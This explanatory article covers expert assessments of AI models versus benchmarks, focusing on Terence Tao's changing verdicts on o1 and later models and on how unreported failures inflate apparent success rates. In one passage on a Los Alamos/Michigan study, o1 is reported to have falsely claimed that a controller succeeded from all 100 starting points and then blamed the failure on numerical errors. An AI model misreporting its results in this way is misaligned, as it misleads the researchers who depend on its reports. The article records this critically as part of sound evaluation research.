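# Expert assessments of frontier AI models and their limits

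## What an expert assessment is and how it differs from a benchmark

An expert assessment of an AI model is a specialist's judgement of how good the model is, based on using it or reading its output. Mathematicians, physicians, programmers and others make such judgements when a new language model appears, and developers, journalists and governments cite them as evidence of what the model can do. A well-known example is the mathematician Terence Tao's remark in September 2024 that working with OpenAI's o1 was like working with "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The other common kind of evidence is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators give to many models to compare their scores.

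o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, that is, a language model that has learned in training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its results improved both with more training of this kind and with more time to work on each question. Such models made specialists' opinions harder to do without. Most people can see that a first-grader's sum is wrong, as Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out, but few can do the same for a solution at doctoral level.

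Expert assessments and benchmarks both rely on experts, but in an assessment the experts judge work the model has produced, while in a benchmark they make their judgments before the model has done anything. Huyen gives the example of a fraud detector, which is good if it matches professional fraud analysts. In an expert assessment, the analysts would review every one of the detector's decisions. For a benchmark, they would label a batch of transactions once, as fraudulent or honest, and a program would compare each new detector's output with those labels.

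### Forms of assessment

The simplest form of expert assessment is the individual report, in which one person tries the model on tasks they choose, without a fixed protocol, and describes what they found. It may be a blog post, a few lines on social media or a quotation in a developer's announcement. It requires few resources and can appear on the day of a release. The assessor can also follow up an odd answer with another question, which no fixed test allows.

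A refereed panel follows a more elaborate procedure. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a project on the grading of university-level proofs, recruited 48 evaluators with at least doctoral coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science and gave each of them only problems from the field in which they publish. Where possible, two evaluators graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. Each evaluator wrote a justification and marked where the errors were. The work took more than 1,000 hours. If the graders don't know which system produced the work, the procedure is called blind refereeing, as in First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics.

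In a survey, many specialists answer the same questions about a model, each from their own experience of it. In a forecast, a specialist predicts what future AI systems will be able to do by some date, or when they will reach a given level of capability.

Red-teaming and uplift studies also employ specialists, but for different purposes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. A red team mainly tries to find failures, rather than measure how often the model succeeds. An uplift study measures people's performance, comparing how well they do a task with and without the model.

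### The steps of an assessment

All forms of expert assessment share the same steps. Someone chooses tasks, someone prompts the model, a specialist reads the output and gives a verdict on some scale, and other people use the verdict. Survey respondents have usually done the early steps on their own, each in a different way, before they see the questions. Forecasters extrapolate from what they have seen or read of earlier models.

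The result of an expert assessment depends a good deal on which tasks the specialist chooses. These may include a problem from current research, an old examination question, or a problem that the previous model failed to solve. Problems chosen this way are not a random sample of the field, and assessors often do not report how many others they tried.

Prompting can vary just as much. The person prompting the model chooses the wording, the number of attempts and whether to point out a mistake and let the model try again. They may also use a harness, which is software that prompts the model repeatedly, checks its drafts and gives it tools such as a calculator or a programming environment. Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a verdict applies to the model and its harness together. The prompter and the judge may also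 be different people. For example, a developer's staff can run the model many times and send a specialist only the best result.

The expert then has to read the output, which is slow. Huyen gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject a gibberish summary in seconds, but judging a coherent one may require reading the book first. An expert can wrongly reject sound work, for instance because the argument is unfamiliar. *QEDBENCH* told its graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its approach. An expert can also make the opposite error, a false positive, by accepting wrong work as right, and fluent prose makes this more likely. With a reasoning model, the expert may also see less than the model wrote, since OpenAI decided to hide o1's raw chain of thought from users and show them a model-generated summary instead.

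The verdict needs a scale or a comparison. *QEDBENCH* uses a scale of six values from 0 to 1, where 0.25 means a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 means an oversight in exposition. When OpenAI compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with its older model GPT-4o, it showed people anonymised answers from both and had them vote for the one they preferred. Individual reports tend to compare the model with a person instead, such as a graduate student, a colleague or a good referee. Readers understand these comparisons immediately, but two assessors may expect quite different things of a graduate student.

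Finally, other people use the verdict in a news story, an investment decision or a policy paper, usually without the tasks and prompts it was based on.

### The same steps in a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives a widely used definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric that together represent a task or set of abilities, and that a community of researchers uses as a shared framework for comparing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds to this definition that the test runs without direct human intervention.

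Two benchmarks will come up often. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, specialists wrote the questions to test understanding beyond what a basic internet search supplies. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The problems range from undergraduate to research level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

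FrontierMath shows how much the makers of a benchmark can decide before testing begins. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the test. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the 338 problems in the current version, and all but twelve are private. Every model receives the same instructions and may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), and once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short Python function that returns a number or another mathematical object. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Epoch AI also tells the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation does not affect the score.

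A benchmark's designers set the tasks, the prompt, the tools, the way answers are read and the scoring scale before anyone tests a model. Only the conclusions people draw from the score are left open.

A benchmark still contains experts' opinions and mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI also relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort a companion set of unsolved problems by significance, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Funding can also matter, and Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

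Using a fixed set of tasks has two well-known drawbacks. One is contamination, the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recall, so the score overstates its ability. One defence is to keep the problems private. Another is to alter existing problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took problems from past olympiads (competitions for secondary-school students) and changed the numbers, the names or the whole formulation. Contamination can also affect an individual report if the assessor poses a problem with a published solution.

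The other drawback of a benchmark is saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed on the test. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. A score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The paper replaces *n* with a smaller number, which widens the margin of error, and compares that margin with the gap between the best model and the fifth-best.

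GPQA was difficult for models when it came out, but it now barely separates the best ones. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% at the benchmark's release in November 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Specialists scored 70% according to *FrontierScience* and 65% according to the Inspect Evals documentation. By September 2026, the top five models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking, which uses a subset of 198 questions, scored between 93.9% and 95.5%. That is a difference of three questions, about one standard error of a single score, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. A specialist assessing a model can switch to harder problems when the old ones become too easy, but the new assessment will not be comparable with the old one.

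### Final answers and proofs

FrontierMath and GPQA use final-answer grading, which scores only whether the end result matches a known answer. Proof grading scores the whole argument. Suppose a model is asked to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms, and it strikes out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator to get 1/4. The answer is correct, but the argument is invalid because only common factors can be cancelled, not common digits. The same method would turn 12/24 into 1/4, when the right value is 1/2. For 16/64, the model would get full marks under final-answer grading but fail under proof grading.

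The difference matters more in harder problems. Luong and colleagues observe that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it, and that many olympiad problems have no short answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that scoring only the answer conflicts with mathematical practice, in which a result without a valid proof does not count even if the number is right.

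Grading proofs is expensive because it requires a competent reader. Luong and colleagues use an olympiad-style scheme that gives 7 points to a complete and rigorous proof, 6 to an almost correct one, 1 to a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0 to a worthless one. Human graders may also give whole-number scores in between. The team also built an AI grader (a language model that judges another model's output), but based its main results on grading by human experts, which it calls the gold standard.

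A proof checker can replace the reader for most of this work. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof that a computer can check step by step. Lean would reject the cancelled sixes because no rule of arithmetic permits that step. An expert must still judge whether the statement in the Lean file means the same thing as the original problem.

A benchmark can also grade final answers and still require something new. The Open Problems edition of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* consists of unsolved problems for which a fairly simple program can check a proposed solution, much as anyone can multiply two factors together without knowing how to find them. Epoch AI chose such problems because research is normally written up in papers in ordinary language, and evaluating those is laborious and error-prone even for humans.

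### What is in dispute

Three questions decide how much weight an expert's verdict can bear.

An expert who compares a model to a graduate student has seen it on particular tasks, with particular prompts and in a particular harness, and any of these may explain the impression as much as the model does. Benchmark results have the same problem. When o1 outscored specialists with doctorates on GPQA, OpenAI cautioned that this did not mean the model was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

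Huyen recalls that after Tao's remark, many people joked that if evaluating AI models already took the brightest human minds, nobody would be qualified to evaluate the next ones. This worry depends on the assumption that judging work takes the same ability as producing it, which is plainly false for multiplication and factoring but much less clearly so for a long research proof in ordinary language.

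Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. A specialist who has used a model for real work may know something that its benchmark score leaves out. But a benchmark has a procedure that others can repeat on the next model, and an individual specialist's report usually does not.

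## Tao's report on o1 and other early individual reports

Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, wrote about o1 in a short series of posts in September 2024, within days of its release. He posted them on Mathstodon, a Mastodon server for mathematicians, and linked to his conversations with the model. Readers could therefore see his prompts and its responses, which individual reports rarely allow. Most people know the report from one sentence, which was based on only one of the things he tried.

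### The four tasks

Tao first asked o1 a vaguely worded question that could be answered by finding the right theorem in the literature, Cramér's theorem from probability theory. Earlier versions of GPT had mentioned some relevant concepts but filled in the details with what Tao called "hallucinated nonsense", as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. o1 found the theorem and gave a perfectly satisfactory answer. Tao does not mention giving it any hints. He had written about the question on Mastodon before without fully revealing the answer, so o1 is unlikely to have just recalled it.

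Tao next gave o1 a hard problem in complex analysis, the branch of mathematics that extends calculus to complex numbers. He had earlier asked GPT-4 to help him write up a proof for it. o1 reached a correct and well-written solution, but only with "a lot of hints and prodding". It did not supply the key ideas itself and made some non-trivial mistakes. Tao thought the result was better than before but still slightly disappointing.

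He described a session of this kind more fully a few weeks later in an interview with Matteo Wong for The Atlantic, *We’re Entering Uncharted Territory for Math* (2024). Tao says he gave o1 a problem he already knew how to solve and tried to guide it. The model ignored his first hint and tried something else, which failed. After he explained this, it carried out his instructions reasonably well, then got stuck again and needed another correction. It managed the routine steps but never found the cleverest ones.

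The third task was to produce a result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Tao praised o1 only for understanding the task well and making a sensible first breakdown of the problem. He could imagine a model of this ability becoming "extremely useful" for such work if someone trained it further on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, and built it into a programmer's editor.

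Tao also gave o1 a question copied from MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer each other's research questions, and got what he called a perfect answer. He noted that the MathOverflow page might have been in o1's training data, which could explain the result. He concluded only that o1 could match such websites on at least some questions of this type.

### The verdict and its revisions

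Tao's famous comparison of o1 to a graduate student comes from his post about the complex analysis problem, on which o1 needed a great deal of help. He wrote that the experience was roughly like advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student, and that previous models had been closer to an actually incompetent one. He made no such comparison for the Cramér question or the MathOverflow question, where o1 had done well, so it reflects his opinion of o1 on only one of the three tasks.

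In the same post, Tao thought it might take only "one or two further iterations" of improved capability, together with tools such as computer algebra packages and proof assistants, for the tool to reach the level of a competent graduate student. He could see it being of significant use in research at that point.

When the programmer Willison (2024) copied the passage to his blog on 15 September, it read "graduate student", without qualification, and his excerpt ended before the forecast. Tao later inserted "(static simulation of a)" before each occurrence of the phrase. He also posted an apology, reported by The Stack, for giving the impression that one could rank human students on a single fixed scale of competence. He wrote that contributing to an existing research project is a relatively minor part of graduate study, and that a student who is weak at it but creative, curious or good at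 exposition may become the more successful mathematician. Because students improve over the years and an individual model has no real capacity for long-term growth, Tao considered static measures sensible for models but inappropriate for people.

In The Atlantic, Tao narrowed the claim further, limiting the comparison to research assistance without changing his rating of o1. He told Wong that people had misread his original wording, which had gone viral, and that he had never meant o1 equalled a graduate student in every aspect of graduate study. He had been interested in it as a research assistant that could work through the tedious computations that follow once a mathematician has an idea. Wong asked whether that made it a mediocre or incompetent research assistant, and Tao agreed.

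Tao also told Wong that he was much more patient with graduate students, because even one who fails a task completely can learn from it. A model may follow a correction for a while and then return to the approach that failed, and it loses the correction in a new session. This matters to anyone using the comparison to predict how useful a model will be. An adviser puts up with a mediocre first-year student partly because of what the student will be able to do by the fourth year, whereas o1 would need the same hints every time.

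### What the comparison fixes and what it leaves open

The sentence is fairly informative for an offhand remark. It describes the model's role as helping with a project that someone else directs. In the surrounding text, Tao also says how much help the model needed, which most praise of AI models omits. He says how the models have changed too, and for the complex analysis problem he bases this on having tried the same problem with both GPT-4 and o1.

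Tao's comparison of o1 to a graduate student does not specify the student's level, which could range from the first month of a master's degree to the point of submitting a thesis. The comparison is based on very few tasks and does not include a failure rate. Tao shared one conversation for the complex analysis problem, which cannot show whether o1 would have solved it again with the same hints, or how it would have done on ten other problems of similar difficulty.

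A group study from the same week shows how much it matters which kind of student the model is compared with. In *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) describe an exercise that began the day after o1's release, following a meeting at the University of Michigan with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked almost twenty researchers to each choose a meaningful problem from their own field and try to solve it with o1-preview. The researchers had five and a half days and examined 16 problems. Among other things, they rated the model as a colleague on a five-step scale from "high school or lower" to "post-doc", with a written definition for each step.

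Most raters at Los Alamos and Michigan chose master's student or PhD student, a small minority chose undergraduate, and one chose post-doc. Part of that spread must come from differences between the problems, but the definitions also had an effect. The scale defines an undergraduate as someone who makes inconsistent contributions and needs guidance from others, which is close to how Tao described his mediocre graduate student. A PhD student on the scale "frequently contributes valuable insights", and Tao saw none in the complex analysis problem. His description and the most common ratings therefore use similar words for rather different performances.

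One participant asked o1 for a controller that would keep an unstable system steady even though the direction in which the control acts varies over time and can reverse, a bit like steering a car whose wheel sometimes works backwards. He had solved this open problem in 2012 in work connected with his doctorate, and he believed the models had not seen his publications. o1 proposed a known method that works only if the direction never changes, and gave a flawed proof that it would work here. Later it claimed that another controller had succeeded from all 100 starting points, but when the researcher ran the code, the system went out of control. When he told o1, it attributed the failure to numerical errors and wrote a new version, which failed in the same way. He described the model as a mixture of a post-doc's memorised knowledge and a confused undergraduate's grasp of the details.

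The model could also be useful even when it made mistakes. A researcher applying Erwin Schrödinger's geometry of colour to a modern colour space had to follow o1's derivation by hand to find a sign error that had spoiled the results, but the project still took two days instead of an estimated two weeks. Pruet and colleagues warn that their study was not meant to be rigorous and that nobody with expertise in survey design had worked on the scales. But it reports failures as well as successes, because participants committed to a problem before they knew how o1 would do on it.

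### Krenn and Kabasares

One of the videos OpenAI released on launch day, *Mario Krenn* (2024), shows Krenn, a physicist who runs the Artificial Scientist Lab at a Max Planck institute in Erlangen, Germany, discussing o1 and quantum physics. A few weeks later, Nature quoted him as finding o1's answers in his field significantly more detailed and coherent than GPT-4o's. This is weaker evidence than Tao's posts, because answers can become more detailed and coherent without being right more often, and the remark doesn't include how many questions he asked or how many answers were wrong. In the same article, Catherine Brownstein, a geneticist at Boston Children's Hospital, made the stronger claim that o1 was "more accurate". Her hospital was testing several AI systems on tasks such as linking patients' characteristics to genes for rare diseases.

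Kyle Kabasares, a data scientist at the Bay Area Environmental Research Institute in California, asked o1 to reproduce part of a program he had written during his physics doctorate to calculate the mass of black holes. According to Astana Hub, a technology site in Kazakhstan, the model took six prompts and about an hour, while Kabasares had needed about ten months. He told Nature that he was "just in awe".

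According to the same Astana Hub account, the program ran on synthetic data that Kabasares had asked the model to create, whereas his research used real astronomical data. To work properly, it would need further inputs and processing with other software. Kabasares concluded that the code could serve as a basis but would require improvement. Comparing the two times also leaves out that he was asking the model for a program that already existed, so he knew what it should compute and could recognise a good result. He had to work this out when he developed the original.

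Kabasares himself signalled a catch by ending his video's title with an asterisk. Let's Play Index, a site that lists videos by number of views, gives the title as "ChatGPT o1 preview + mini Wrote My PhD Code in 1 Hour*" and shows more than 107,000 views. Another of his videos, in which he fact-checks o1-preview on graduate-level astronomy problems, has about 10,000.

### How the reports became evidence

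AI/ML API's *GPT o1*, a promotional guide from a vendor of AI services, omits this caveat. It turns the astrophysics test into the story of "Alex", a frustrated doctoral student who struggles with his code for ten months until o1 solves the problem in one hour. Kabasares had already finished his code and was testing whether o1 could reproduce it. Solving a problem that a person could not would be a much bigger achievement.

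Other retellings omitted details but invented nothing. Human Progress published an excerpt from Nature's article that included o1's benchmark scores and the opinion of Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit organisation FutureHouse, that o1 had ended a year and a half of disappointing progress. The excerpt omits White's remarks that the model was too unreliable to use without close checking and that a novice couldn't tell when one of its laboratory protocols was "bunk". Its readers therefore don't learn that White found o1 useful specifically for experts.

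Journalists mostly kept the caveats in Tao's posts but changed the question he had addressed. NextShark's *‘World’s greatest living mathematician’ shares his thoughts on AI* accurately mentions the hints and the missing ideas, but presents the posts as a finding that o1 "still falls short of replacing human mathematicians", whereas Tao had compared o1 with earlier models and with an assistant. The Stack called the posts a "gently brutal" review, although Tao had described o1 as a more capable tool than its predecessors and predicted that it would soon improve.

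Launch material for o1 generalized from one expert's field to a broader use. *OpenAI ChatGPT Model Update Offers Advanced Reasoning*, a news item on the release, repeats OpenAI's claim that physicists could use o1 to generate the complicated formulas they need in quantum optics. Krenn's video shows that a physicist had tried the model and liked it. It doesn't show how often such formulas are right, and a developer is unlikely to feature an unimpressed expert in its launch.

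Commentators also used Tao's sentence as evidence in arguments about AI progress as a whole. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, one author argues that AI systems keep achieving, through better pattern-matching, whatever people say requires real understanding. The author recalls that in 2020 GPT-2 failed to add 2+1 and that the critic Gary Marcus took such failures as a sign that scaling had failed, then quotes Tao's comparison to describe AI "now". The quotation includes the words "static simulation", so the author had seen the revised text. But the author uses it to describe what "working with AIs" is like, whereas Tao had described one model on one problem.

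In 2025, users of LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and AI, discussed whether the progress of recent models was real. One participant used Tao's report more carefully, answering a sceptic by pointing out that Tao had found GPT-4 incompetent at graduate-level mathematics and o1-preview mediocre but not entirely incompetent. The participant wrote that this would be a strange thing to report if there were no difference between the models.

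This argument avoids several of the weaknesses described above. It works whichever graduate student Tao had in mind, as long as he pictured the same one for both models. It depends on there being a step from incompetent to mediocre, but not on the size of that step. Tao was also comparing the new model with transcripts or memories of his own earlier attempts, not with somebody else's account.

The comparison was still not a controlled experiment. Tao knew which model he was using, and the assignments may not have been identical, because he asked GPT-4 to help write up a proof of the complex analysis result but had o1 work towards a solution. He also reported an earlier result for only two tasks, the complex analysis problem and the Cramér question. If the models were equally good and chance alone decided which gave the better answer, o1 would come out ahead on both about one time in four.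 Chance is less plausible than this suggests, because the difference on the Cramér question was between nonsense and a correct answer, but two tasks are still a small sample.

The Los Alamos and Michigan study provides an independent check, since several of its participants also tried older models. One researcher needed the expected value of an expression in random vectors on high-dimensional spheres. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only partial progress, even after several hints, while o1-preview solved the whole problem on its first attempt. Participants working on power grids, protein design and computer security puzzles also found o1-preview clearly better than earlier GPT models. The control theorist, however, thought it about as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A researcher designing capsules for nuclear fusion experiments ran about ten simulations with each model and did not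 find o1-preview's designs substantially better than GPT-4o's. In a project on forecasting turbulence from sparse measurements, o1-preview was reported to be slower and wordier than its predecessor.

So the reply to the sceptic refutes the claim that nothing had changed, but it isn't evidence of a general advance, because other specialists saw little improvement on their own problems in the same week. The participant also broadened Tao's verdict from the experience of advising on a problem to competence "at graduate-level math".

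Another participant in the LessWrong discussion posted Tao's full text, including the apology, and drew a different lesson from it. Tao had listed what makes a good mathematician apart from solving problems set by others. To this participant, the list suggested that AI systems might get full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and still be far from revolutionising pure mathematics. Both readings are compatible with what Tao wrote.

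### Tao's later verdicts

Over the next two years Tao went from trying models on problems he could already solve to using them in his own research. In November 2025, he announced a paper with Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Adam Zsolt Wagner on mathematical exploration with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose solutions and a program evaluates and refines them (Tao, 2025). In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he said 2025 was the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

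The best-known later verdict came in March 2026, when Tao said at a conference at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, that AI models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because they now saved more time than they wasted. Nicholson (2026), in *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's own forum, compares this with his 2024 graduate-student remark and calls the new verdict much warmer. By 2026, Tao was using AI to search the literature, write code, make plots, run calculations and find out quickly whether an approach was worth pursuing. According to Nicholson, he regarded current models as useful assistants, not peers, and did not rely on them much for deep original ideas.

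In a podcast interview with Patel the same year, also called *Terence Tao*, he made similar judgements in more detail. He estimated that his current papers would take him five times as long without AI. But he would not write such papers without it, since the extra work was in things like plots, numerical experiments and a deeper literature search. If he wrote one of his 2020 papers again at the same level, AI would not save him much time. He still used pen and paper for the hardest part of a problem.

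Tao told Patel that when all the standard methods leave a hole in an argument, a model may suggest ways to fill it, but following them up often "wastes more time than it saves". He said almost exactly the reverse at the March conference, but the two statements are consistent because they concern different tasks. Models saved him time on literature searches, code and routine calculations, and wasted it when he was looking for a new idea. Whether AI saves Tao time overall therefore depends on how he divides his week between the two kinds of work.

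By then Tao was also known for judging AI's results in mathematics, and Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* calls him a "prominent scorekeeper" for AI in his field. Much of this work concerned the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI tools had helped to solve about fifty of them. *The Edge of Mathematics*, a later article in The Atlantic, observes that much of the excitement came from Tao's role as adjudicator and that his approval seemed to legitimise the promises of AI companies. Tao himself was less excited and spoke of "cheap wins". He told Patel that almost all of the fifty were problems on which hardly anyone had published anything. He also gave a success rate, which his verdict on o1 had lacked, saying that in systematic trials an AI tool solved any given problem perhaps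 1% or 2% of the time.

Tao was more impressed by the solution to Erdős problem 1196, which dates from 1966 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. An amateur named Price solved it by prompting ChatGPT. According to Nature, people who had tried the problem before had begun by rephrasing it in terms of probability theory, while ChatGPT solved it in its original terms. Tao said that the solution nevertheless implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. The model had found a route that specialists had missed, whereas in 2024 o1 had not produced the key ideas of a proof that Tao could already write. But he told Scientific American that the problem was perhaps easier than people had expected and that everyone had taken a slight wrong turn at the first move.

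After this, Tao's public remarks focused less and less on the models' abilities. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* (2026) describes his address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 24 July as a speech about an unprecedented threat to the profession. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), the address was about the need for mathematicians to ask philosophical questions about their field's goals and values. He went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, where The Indian Express quotes him as saying that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the destination, and feared that reaching them too fast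 with automated tools would cut the exploration short.

In September 2024, Tao expected AI models to be of significant use in research once they reached the level of a competent graduate student with suitable tools. By March 2026 they were, and AI systems were working together with proof assistants, as he had suggested. Whether this took one or two iterations is harder to say, because he did not define an iteration and hedged the forecast with "it may only take". His 2023 prediction, that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics if used correctly, was easier to check. He told Patel that he was "pretty pleased" with how it looked.

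### One judge over two years

Tao's verdicts are hard to compare over time, although OpenAI read a trend from them in its article of March 2026. Having a single judge removes one source of error, since Tao presumably had much the same idea of a graduate student in 2026 as in 2024, but nearly everything else changed, including the question he was addressing. In 2024 he was asking how much help a model needed with a problem he could solve, and in March 2026 whether using models was worth his time. By October 2026 he was discussing what faster problem-solving does to mathematics. His greater alarm is probably evidence of better models rather than worse ones.

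Tao's own expectations and skill may also change between assessments. He told Patel that people get used to new technology very quickly, and that the AI of 2026 would have been stunning in 2021. If his expectations rise with each generation of models, his verdicts will understate the progress between them. His growing skill could lead him to overstate it. Someone who has used these tools for two years knows which jobs to give them and how to word the request, so part of the time he now saves may be due to his skill. Tao also had direct contact with AI developers. In December 2024, for example, he discussed AI and mathematical discovery with Mark Chen of OpenAI at an event organised by the company.

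Very small numbers given in interviews are especially easy to misread. In 2024 Tao told Wong that his feedback to GPT-4 might make up 0.00001% of the training data for GPT-5. In 2026 he told Patel that what a user had just done with a model might be 0.001% of the data for the next generation. Both times he meant "almost nothing", so the hundredfold difference between the figures is not evidence of an increase.

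A few observations recur in a comparable form and are more useful than the overall verdicts. Tao said in both interviews that a model forgets what it has done when the user starts a new session. He also noted a lack of ideas from the models in September 2024, again to Wong, and again in the spring of 2026, when the tasks were much harder. Because he had looked for the same thing each time, the proof of problem 1196 can be recognized as a change, or at least an exception.

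To compare models properly over time, Tao would have had to keep a set of problems private, give every new model the same number of hints and attempts, and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would have been a small benchmark with Tao as the grader. He had published his conversation about the complex analysis problem, so new models might soon have been trained on it, making it a poor test. The private problems would eventually have stopped being useful too, once models could solve nearly all of them.

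Tao's comparison of a model to a graduate student meanwhile became standard in other people's reports. In March 2026 the physicist Matthew Schwartz described a project with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website subtitled "The AI grad student". He guided the model through a real calculation in theoretical physics without touching a file himself. The project produced a paper in two weeks, after more than 110 drafts. He would normally expect that to take a year. In 2024, o1 had needed a lot of prodding from Tao to finish a single problem.

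## Why individual reports can mislead

In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao said that most of the evidence about AI and mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom go through his complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős*. People announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, and they rarely publish the prompts, which would show how much a mathematician steered the model. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. An honest report by a competent specialist can have all of these faults, because they concern what the report leaves out.

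### Successes without a denominator

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, obtained with its model Astra. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many, which left the success rate unknown. According to eWeek, the next credible test would be a set of open problems, fixed in advance, with every failure counted.

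Epoch AI published a test of this kind on 1 September. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems, chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems that were still open. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two models from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

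Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the conjectures at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that this is not a benchmark result, since the number of attempts and the budget varied by problem. But because Epoch AI also published the failures, its figures show how omitting them changes a success rate. Astra succeeded in 14 attempts in total across the five conjectures.

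| Attempts a reader hears about | Successes | Attempts | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the successful ones | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| All attempts on the five solved conjectures | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| All attempts on conjectures tried at least twice | 14 | 192 | 7% |
| The fixed-budget run, one attempt each | 2 | 68 | 3% |

Every row is about the same model, but someone who reads only about the solved problems would conclude that Astra usually succeeds, even if the report includes a few failed attempts on those problems.

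Costs also look smaller when a report counts only successful attempts. The cheapest success, a disproof of problem 74, cost $47, and all 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600. But Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all of its attempts, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems.

Individual reports can mislead even when nobody hides anything. Suppose many people try a model and report every success, but only a fraction *r* of the failures becomes public. If the true success rate is *p*, the success rate in the public record will be *p*/(*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)). With Astra's 2 successes and 66 failures, and one failure in twenty reported, readers would hear of 2 successes and about 3 failures, and would estimate a success rate of 38% instead of 3%. The fraction of failures reported may be even lower than one in twenty, since few people write posts about failed attempts.

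A fixed rule can also hide an important result. Astra disproved a third conjecture during the fixed-budget run, but Epoch AI had metered its spending at an older model's prices. At Astra's real prices the attempt had cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The conjecture was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The disproof adds nothing to the benchmark score, though an individual report would surely have led with it.

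Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a mass release of proofs by OpenAI that month. This 25% cannot be compared with Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, after any number of attempts.

### A random sample of conjectures

Bloom chose problems for their difficulty, so results on his set are weak evidence of how a model would do on more ordinary research questions. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled conjectures at random instead. They collected conjectures from mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026, and used language models to remove any that were already settled or that the papers mentioned only as background. They then drew 200 of the remaining papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that a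 few papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

They then gave the conjectures to three OpenAI models, without any hints about the mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol received all 200, each with the full paper and access to web search, and proposed a proof or counterexample for 82. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro received the other 118 with the failed attempts and proposed answers to 26. GPT-6 Astra Pro received the last 92 with both earlier attempts and proposed answers to 17. In total, the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (about 63%), of which 70 were counterexamples and 55 were proofs. A new instance of the model that wrote each answer then checked it, and 84% of the answers passed, covering a little over half of the 200 conjectures.

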